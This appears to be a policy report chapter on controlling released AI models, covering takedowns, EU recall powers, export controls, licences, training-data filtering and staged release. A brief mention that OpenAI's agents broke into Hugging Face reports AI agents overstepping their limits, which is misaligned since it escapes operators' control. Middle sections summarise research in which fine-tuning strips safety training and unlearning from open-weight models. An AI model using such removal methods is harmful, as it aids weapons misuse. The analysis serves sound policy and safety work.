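Hosting sites could start by using hashes to identify every identical copy of a model, then counting downloads of all the copies for several months before and after a removal. They would need to separate downloads by people from automated ones, and to compare the trend with that of a similar old model that stayed up, for the same reason that a study of GPT-4o's removal would need a comparison group. The count would also show how quickly re-uploads replaced the original.

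Researchers could use a harmless model to measure how much harder a takedown makes installation. They could ask volunteers with different levels of skill to install the model, some from its normal page and others after the researchers had removed that page, and record how many gave up and how long the rest took. The results would probably understate how much a takedown deters casual users, since volunteers who have agreed to try will persist longer than someone acting on a whim.

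Thorn wants organisations to publish how common abuse material is before and after a safeguard takes effect. To assess a takedown, they would also need to know which model made each image, because the total could stay the same while users switch to another model. Counts of new victims would be even more useful, especially in schools, where casual users may do much of the harm.

Police records could help show how a takedown affects determined users. Suppose investigators find a withdrawn model on seized computers and can establish that 220 owners got it in the 22 months before the takedown and 110 in the 22 months after. New acquisitions would have fallen from ten a month to five. The takedown's own effect would be smaller, because some of that fall might reflect the appeal of newer models and police have had less time to catch the later group. No takedown at that date could have stopped the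 220 earlier owners from getting the model.

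## What the law can require for versions already released

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 voluntarily. To force an old version out of use, a government needs a law that covers models released before the law was passed, and someone to enforce it against. That would be the operator if the model is hosted, but it may be thousands of people the government cannot identify if the weights have been downloaded. The European Union has given its regulator an explicit power to recall AI models, while the United States has relied more on export controls.

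### Europe's extra time for older models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind a model's "provider", the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules applied, according to the current text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept this date. They also added a December 2026 deadline for older systems that generate text, images, audio or video, but it covers only the labelling of AI-made content.

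Some old versions, including the last GPT-4o snapshots, should be gone before the deadline. The first GPT-5 snapshot is dated 7 August 2025, which seems to be five days too late to qualify for the extra time, though that depends on what counts as a new model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and that anything the provider later makes from the result is still the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that under the draft a provider's own fine-tuning could create a new model.

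The March and April versions in the first section's example would therefore legally be one model, because the developer made the second by fine-tuning the first. This rule sensibly lets a developer keep its extra time to comply when it releases a safer version of an old model. It can also give a version released in 2026 until August 2027 to comply, if that version comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in July 2025.

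Treating both versions as one model is less helpful when only one is dangerous. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must keep assessing and reducing serious risks for as long as the models are in use. It is unclear whether good test results for the April version would satisfy that duty while customers can still rent the March version.

For most other old models, compliance in 2027 will largely mean documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission does not require retraining or unlearning where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must explain any such gap in its copyright policy and data summary, which suggests that the Commission was thinking about training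 data rather than weak refusals. None of these ordinary duties requires a provider to update an old version's safety training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-weight models are also exempt from some paperwork if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence and make no money from access to the model. They need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very powerful open-weight model has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic.

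Some older models are probably too small for any of these rules. The Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, on about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

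That is just under the threshold, but the test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a model as general-purpose if it were capable enough.

A large old model may also escape the strictest duties as newer ones overtake it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission makes that comparison at the time of notification and expects the standard to rise. The provider of a 2024 model might therefore have a better case in 2027 than at launch, even though the model is no less capable. Critics raise the same difficulty about marginal risk.

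### What a recall order could achieve

The European Commission's strongest power comes from *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an official evaluation has found, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged.

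The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores such a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them.

Article 93 makes no exception for open-weight models or for models released before the Act. However, a provider that has until August 2027 to comply could reasonably object to a recall based on its failure to comply before then. The Commission would have a better case if it relied on evidence that the model was dangerous.

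The operator of a hosted model could obey a recall within hours by refusing requests from the EU or switching the model off everywhere. It would also have to make sure cloud companies stopped selling the model. Recalling published weights is much harder. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as a measure *aiming* to get the system back or disable it. It doesn't define a recall of a model separately, but if the same meaning applies, a developer might comply by making a serious effort, even if most copies survived.

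Suppose the Commission orders the recall of the March version after the developer has published its weights.

| Who has a copy | Does the order bind them? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | It deletes its page, closes its own service and tells users to switch |
| A cloud company that rents out the model | Usually not | It may stop, to protect its reputation or limit its legal risk |
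| A site that hosts re-uploaded copies | Usually not | It may remove exact copies but miss altered ones |
| A hospital that fine-tuned the model | No | It may switch if it hears of the recall |
| A criminal with the file on a laptop | No | Nothing changes |

The order leaves out so many people because it is addressed to the provider. A person who modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the developer trained the March version on 15 trillion tokens, someone fine-tuning the whole model would have to use about 5 trillion to cross that line. Removing its refusals might take 10 million:

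10 million / 5 trillion = 1/500,000

The threshold protects ordinary businesses from heavy duties when they adapt a model. It also means a volunteer who removes a model's refusals and posts the result is very unlikely to count as the provider of the modified model.

A recall would still do more than a voluntary takedown. Companies with lawyers would be reluctant to keep selling a model that the Commission had called dangerous, and the developer would have to contact the customers it knew about. Like a takedown, a recall would work best soon after release. A public announcement could prompt people to save copies, as Civitai's did. The Commission could reduce that problem by keeping the early discussions private, and its duty to protect confidential information should make this easier.

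EU policy already reflects these limits. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release.

### American export controls

Export controls are federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). Their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act. They bind the exporter, who may need a licence to send a product to a particular country or customer.

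In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. American export law has long exempted published information, so a developer could avoid the rule by publishing a model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

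The government applied export controls to hosted models the following year. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It was selling Fable 5 again by July.

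The directive shows how quickly a government can remove a released model when one company controls it. But it was crude, because it also cut off American customers it was not meant to affect. Its legal basis is open to question, because people who query a hosted model never receive the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the directive could not have stopped people from running downloaded copies.

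Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint would be something that abusers need and that belongs to a company the government can reach. The weights of an old model are a poor candidate once they have spread. MacCarthy's suggestions are hosting sites and large cloud companies. Chips are another possibility for very large models. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so just storing it in the memory of 80-gigabyte chips requires:

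2,000 / 80 = 25 chips

Compressing each weight to 4 bits reduces the model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on seven chips. Chip controls can make the largest models harder to run abroad, but compression weakens this effect. The controls don't prevent anyone from running a 4-gigabyte model on a laptop, and many old models are that small.

American law also has trouble reaching companies and users in other countries. MacCarthy accepts this and proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers, such as biological weapons. To give the United States more leverage, he would require developers to follow its safety rules before selling any model there, open or closed. He thinks it is a mistake that the federal government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. A review could at least identify which published models were dangerous enough to justify action against hosts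 and cloud companies.

Just Security's more basic objection is that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse, because an American who downloads an American model and uses it to plan a crime in the United States has not exported anything.

### The First Amendment

An American law against sharing a model might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

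There is a reasonable case that the First Amendment protects model weights as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code, in a dispute over export rules for encryption software. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, much as they publish data. The case for weights is weaker than for source code, though, because nobody can read billions of weights to learn how a problem was solved, and people mostly want the file for what it does. Courts have given governments more room to regulate what software does than the ideas it expresses, so they might uphold some restrictions even if weights are speech.

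Courts would be most suspicious of a rule that required permission before publication, because it would stop speech before anyone had heard it. They have generally expected such systems to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. If thousands of copies of an old model are already in circulation, the government may also struggle to show that a ban on sharing it does enough good to justify the restriction. Evidence about how many casual users a takedown stops would therefore be useful to courts as well as researchers.

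The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it doesn't stop Hugging Face from deleting a model or Anthropic from retiring one. It is less clear whether the First Amendment applies when officials pressure a company into acting. MacCarthy describes the federal review programme as "voluntary in name only" because a developer that refuses to cooperate could face export controls.

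### State laws and shutdown requirements

The main state laws on advanced AI deal more with disclosure than with removal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Under SB 53, a developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Keeping an old version on sale does not require a new report, and SB 53 gives officials no power to recall old versions.

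SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The requirement covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, not downloaded copies. A federal "kill switch" law would also fail to reach those copies, because a file of weights on its own cannot receive a shutdown signal.

### Licences that require updates

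A developer can also try to control a published model through its licence, but ordinary open-source licences are little help. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2 under one such licence, then quickly deleted it because it had not tested the model for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model and shared it again, and Microsoft could not withdraw their permission to use it.

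Gagnon and colleagues propose a clause that would let the developer require every user to update to a new version, accept new limits on use or stop using the model. The developer could use the clause only in good faith, to fix a fault, prevent harm to society or avoid legal liability. It would have to treat all users alike, so it could not single out a competitor or start charging for a model it had given away. Users would get time to adapt, and anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too.

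Their example is a model that analyses how people walk, which a developer publishes to help prevent accidents at work. The developer later learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. It could ban that use, or revoke the licence if there were too many ways to abuse the model. In either case, it would give users 30 days to comply.

A licence clause ordering users to stop using an old version covers only versions published under that licence. A developer that released a model in 2024 under an irrevocable licence cannot add the clause to those copies now. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 told users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version", yet people were still downloading the old model in very large numbers years later. That wording was much vaguer than an order to stop, so its failure is only weak evidence against such an order.

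Honest users would have good reason to dislike the stronger clause. A hospital might spend months testing a model and then have to replace it within weeks. Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users will avoid these licences, and suggest allowing more time for more difficult changes. The Free Software Foundation, which promotes software that anyone can use and modify, does not consider software free if its developer can revoke the licence of someone who has done nothing wrong. The clause might also cost a developer the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions in an open-source licence, but a right to end all use goes much further than a ban on particular uses.

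The developer would normally have to enforce the licence by suing for breach of contract or copyright infringement. A victim of misuse usually could not enforce it, because the agreement is between the developer and the user. It is also not settled whether copyright protects weights produced by an automatic training process. If it does not, the developer may have no claim against someone who got the file from a stranger and never agreed to the terms.

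Telling users about a licence change is also difficult. The systems that store and copy files on sites such as Hugging Face cannot send a new licence to existing copies. Gagnon and colleagues suggest email lists or automatic notices from the hosting sites. Companies could also learn of changes through the scanning tools they already use to check their software's licences.

The clause would affect businesses most. A company that sells a product built on the old version is easy to identify and locate, and it has money to lose. If it ignored a notice about a dangerous fault and someone was hurt, the notice could help the victim show that the company had been negligent, even if the developer never sued. If copyright does protect the weights, revoking the licence would also let the developer demand that American hosting sites remove copies, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak.

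None of this would put much pressure on an anonymous abuser. To sue him, the developer would have to discover that he had the model, learn his name and find a court with jurisdiction over him. If he runs the model offline, the developer may never discover that he has it. Someone prepared to go to prison for making a weapon is also unlikely to delete a model because its licence has changed, and if the police catch him, he will face more serious charges than using an outdated version.

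## What can be decided before weights are released

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can correct them, test them or keep them to itself. It can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards, so Tse and colleagues call release one-directional. A developer that waits can still publish later or not at all, and it can roughly estimate the value of keeping that choice.

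### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model has a serious flaw nobody has noticed, which would do 100 units of harm a month. If it hosts the model, it will find and fix the flaw within a month. If it publishes the weights, people will go on using flawed copies for 24 months. The expected losses are:

hosted: 0.05 × 100 × 1 = 5

open-weight: 0.05 × 100 × 24 = 120

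The developer could also host the model for a month and then publish corrected weights. If any flaw is sure to show up in that month, the expected loss falls from 120 to 5, so the delay is worthwhile if it loses less than 115 units of benefit. People can still use the hosted model during that month, so they lose only the extra benefit of having the weights, such as a hospital's ability to run the model in its own building. If that extra benefit is 20 units a month, waiting is better by 95 units.

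No hosted period is sure to reveal every flaw. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A more realistic assumption might be that each month of hosting has an even chance of revealing a hidden flaw. If q is the chance that the model still has one, another month of hosting prevents half of the 24-month loss but exposes users to the flaw for a month longer. The month is therefore worth:

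q × (0.5 × 2,400 − 100) = 1,100q

Each month in which nothing turns up makes a flaw less likely, so each further month is worth less.

| Month of hosting | Chance of a hidden flaw at the start | Harm avoided | Benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Second | 2.6% | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Third | 1.3% | 14 | 20 | −6 |

With these numbers, the developer should publish after two uneventful months, or after five if the flaw would do ten times as much harm.

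The answer changes if an equally capable open-weight model already exists. Abusers can use that one, so a flaw in the new model might add only 10 units of harm a month. Publishing at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12 units, and hosting the model for a month first would reduce this to 0.5 if it were sure to reveal the flaw. The delay would avoid 11.5 units of expected harm but forgo 20 units of benefit, so the developer should publish at once.

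But honest users can turn to the existing model too. If that reduces the benefit lost by waiting from 20 units to 5, waiting is worthwhile again. A developer that argues "people can get this elsewhere" has to apply the argument to the benefits of its release as well as the harms. The argument also fails for flaws that hurt a model's own users, as with GPT-4o.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

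A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data before training a model. A model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge of it for an abuser to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of the same collection.

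Their filter had two stages. The first looked for words associated with dangerous biology and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 91 percent of the documents. In the second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts classified the remaining documents to determine which to remove. The two stages together used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, including a lot of harmless science.

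The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random among the four options, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model did not see the options side by side.

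The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense barely changed. To simulate misuse, the team then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models still showed little knowledge of the subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

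That is a big improvement, but it doesn't show how the models would stand up to someone with more money. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The models' original training used 550 billion tokens, so the attack amounted to:

300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05 percent

A well-funded group could train for far longer, but it would need suitable text. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the difficulty of getting such text would delay anyone.

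A filtered model can still use information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material, prevented this. However, no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

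How much this matters depends on what the abuser can find without the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can retrieve the dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. But experts search better than beginners because they know what to look for. A model that knows the subject may also search better than one that doesn't, which would make filtering useful even against abusers with search tools. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

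Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while removing offensive text does little to stop a model from producing it. They leave open whether filtering can work against cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

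OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b shows that partial filtering may achieve little. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. It found no clear difference in biology knowledge between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology text it had not halved, so a model can evidently still learn a subject from half as many papers. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their word list caught, but their models were also far smaller and less capable than gpt-oss, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model.

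Even so, specialists rate filtering highly. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, names it as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which outsiders have full access to the weights. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026) called filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

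### Training that resists removal

A developer that has already trained its model can try to make the safety training harder to undo. Researchers have tested many methods, including circuit breaking and training the model against simulated tampering, but so far none has lasted long against a determined tester.

Inventors of these methods often report that the methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers run the tests, the best methods last for only several hundred training steps. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning". The 21 open-weight models in the study described earlier included five trained to resist tampering, and the researchers made all five harmful.

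The likely reason is that this kind of training hides knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite research finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can do, and that a little more training restores the hidden ability. Their own results fit this explanation. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover, still lacked the knowledge afterward.

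Some methods hold out longer, but they tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats. This often raised its scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because it still learned the vocabulary from the false documents.

A stronger method would need to be very expensive to defeat, because only one group has to defeat it and publish the result. If it costs $100,000 to do this (an invented figure) and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cost is:

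$100,000 / 10,000 = $10 per person

Removal-resistant training still helps honest businesses, which could fine-tune a model without accidentally weakening its refusals. It could also delay the first unrestricted copy. But a developer deciding whether to release the weights should assume that such a copy will appear.

### Testing the model an abuser could make

An ordinary safety test of a model can be very misleading about an altered copy. When OpenAI asked gpt-oss questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the model refused and scored zero. An altered copy scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between intact and altered models widens as models get bigger, so testing only the intact model becomes less informative as models improve.

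OpenAI made the altered copy itself, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could improve an existing model but not train a similar one from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

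They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help to create known threats. They also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that people could already download.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
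|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| Cyberattack exercises | Worse, or equally unsuccessful | Not compared |

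In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's performance on cyberattack tasks. The model had not been refusing them, and it mostly failed because it managed its time badly or stopped too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints. These results are now well out of date as a guide to what open-weight models can do, but they were relevant to OpenAI's decision at the time.

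OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so their comparison probably underestimated those models and exaggerated what gpt-oss added. But their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple, so a real adversary might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

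The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an abuser might get through jailbreaks. A real abuser would have to get past o3's refusals and avoid OpenAI's monitoring every time. With gpt-oss, he needs only one altered copy, and nobody monitors how he uses it. A hosted model and an open-weight model with the same scores can therefore carry quite different risks.

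In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI judged its model against "a moving target", by its own rules and without outside oversight. The first objection is a good one, because small increases in risk can add up, and Wallace and colleagues themselves say developers should consider total risk as well. The complaint about oversight would apply to nearly every developer. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of assessment before release.

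Outside auditors could repeat OpenAI's exercise if developers gave them the weights before release. The auditors would have less reason to stop early than a company with a launch date. But Krueger's warning still applies to an audit that finds nothing, because a better-funded or more inventive abuser might succeed where the auditors failed.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before it gives up control. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model unusually good at continuing text. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights, then released larger ones in May and August. It published the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

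OpenAI spent those nine months studying with universities how people might misuse the model, and built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full version's text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention. GPT-2 turned out to be too weak to do much damage, but the company could not be sure of that in February. The delay did little lasting harm to researchers.

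The experiment also showed that others can cut a delay short by training their own version of the model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of OpenAI's full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of donated computing power. From then on, people could get similar capabilities without access to OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, so the early stages showed how people used weaker models. Z.AI staged GLM-5.3 by access in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of harmful uses and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Staging by access is more informative because early users have the same model everyone will eventually get. Developers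 should host the model during the early stages, since weights shared with approved users can leak, as LLaMA's did.

A hosted stage reveals jailbreaks and unexpected uses, but not what an altered copy could do, because customers can't change the weights. A developer therefore needs both a hosted stage and a test like OpenAI's.

Researchers are also looking for options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer could keep a few of the model's layers on its own servers while users run the rest, or tie the model to particular secure chips. Casper and colleagues note that splitting a model makes it slower, that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that secure chips are expensive and specialised. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size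 of gpt-oss.

Defenders can use the delay to prepare. For example, software companies could use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. Suppose that the model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used programs and that their makers repair 250 a month. After three months, 250 are left. But if only 60 percent of organisations install the repairs, the average organisation still has this many open flaws:

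250 + 0.4 × 750 = 550

Three months of preparation has removed just under half of the danger but has barely helped the slowest organisations. Fixing software flaws may also be harder to speed up than finding them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new AI models have abruptly increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so its maintainers have far more to fix.

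Defences against biological weapons take longer to build. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which requires many companies and governments to act. Delaying a release by a few months would give them little of the time they need, so a developer whose model could seriously help with biological weapons would have to wait much longer or not release the weights at all.

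### The dispute over open releases

American politicians began to consider stronger measures in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, and that the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers of open models for allegedly stealing American technology. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration about a possible outright ban. They argued that cutting off access to foreign models would weaken American startups and leave the market to a few large companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

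Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the letter mentioned earlier, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at launch, according to Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026), while Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, including OpenAI. By 3 August Microsoft put the number above 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

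The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibiting them. They argued that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argued that keeping a model closed does not in itself make it safe, since outsiders may be unable to detect its failures, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to invest in computing power, shared data and better ways of testing models.

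Dario Amodei's reply, described earlier, accepted open models that lack dangerous capabilities and called for rigorous testing before release, so the two sides are closer than the public argument suggests. A company can oppose a ban and still hold back a model that does badly in tests. OpenAI, which signed the letter, had delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing.

Their underlying disagreement is about who benefits most when everyone has a dangerous ability. The signatories' case is strongest for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and Hugging Face's own investigators had needed an open one. Even there, Zhang cites an early poll in which experts tended to think that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term, because an attacker needs only one of the many ways in that a defender has to guard. The case is much weaker for biological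 weapons, because a hospital gains little protection from a model that can help someone make a virus.

The argument about single points of failure is a good reason to have capable open models, but it doesn't require developers to publish each new model on the day they finish it. Amodei's position also has a problem, because if no test can prove a model safe, a rule that demanded proof would amount to the ban the signatories fear. A workable rule has to specify which tests developers must run, how hard they must try to make the model dangerous, and what result is bad enough to stop the release.

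Several proposals make the conditions for release stricter as models become more capable. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the most advanced weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. In Tse and colleagues' framework of green, yellow and red zones, described earlier, a developer can fully release a green model if even altered versions of it would pose an acceptable risk, while a yellow model gets a staged or restricted release. The framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

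The framework lets the limits shift as society's defences improve. The same model might be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in three years, once DNA synthesis companies screen their orders properly. This is sensible, but it gives developers an incentive to be optimistic about defences they do not run. It would be safer to let the people responsible for those defences decide when the defences are ready.

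Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with only light checks for models well below them. This saves small developers a lot of work. But this standard keeps rising, like the one in the EU's rules, so fixed limits have to override it, such as whether a model gives a beginner meaningful help with a biological weapon.

These conditions are mostly voluntary, and a careful developer can lose much of the benefit of waiting if a competitor doesn't follow them. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months. A flaw in the careful developer's model would then add 100 units of harm a month for three months and only 10 a month for the other 21. The expected loss from publishing at once is:

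0.05 × (3 × 100 + 21 × 10) = 25.5

Even if a month of hosting were sure to reveal the flaw, it would still bring a loss of 5 units, so waiting would reduce losses by 20.5 units, barely more than the 20 it gives up. If the rival had to meet the same conditions and held its model back, the reduction would be close to the original 115. A shared standard could therefore make a delay worthwhile for developers that would gain almost nothing by waiting alone.
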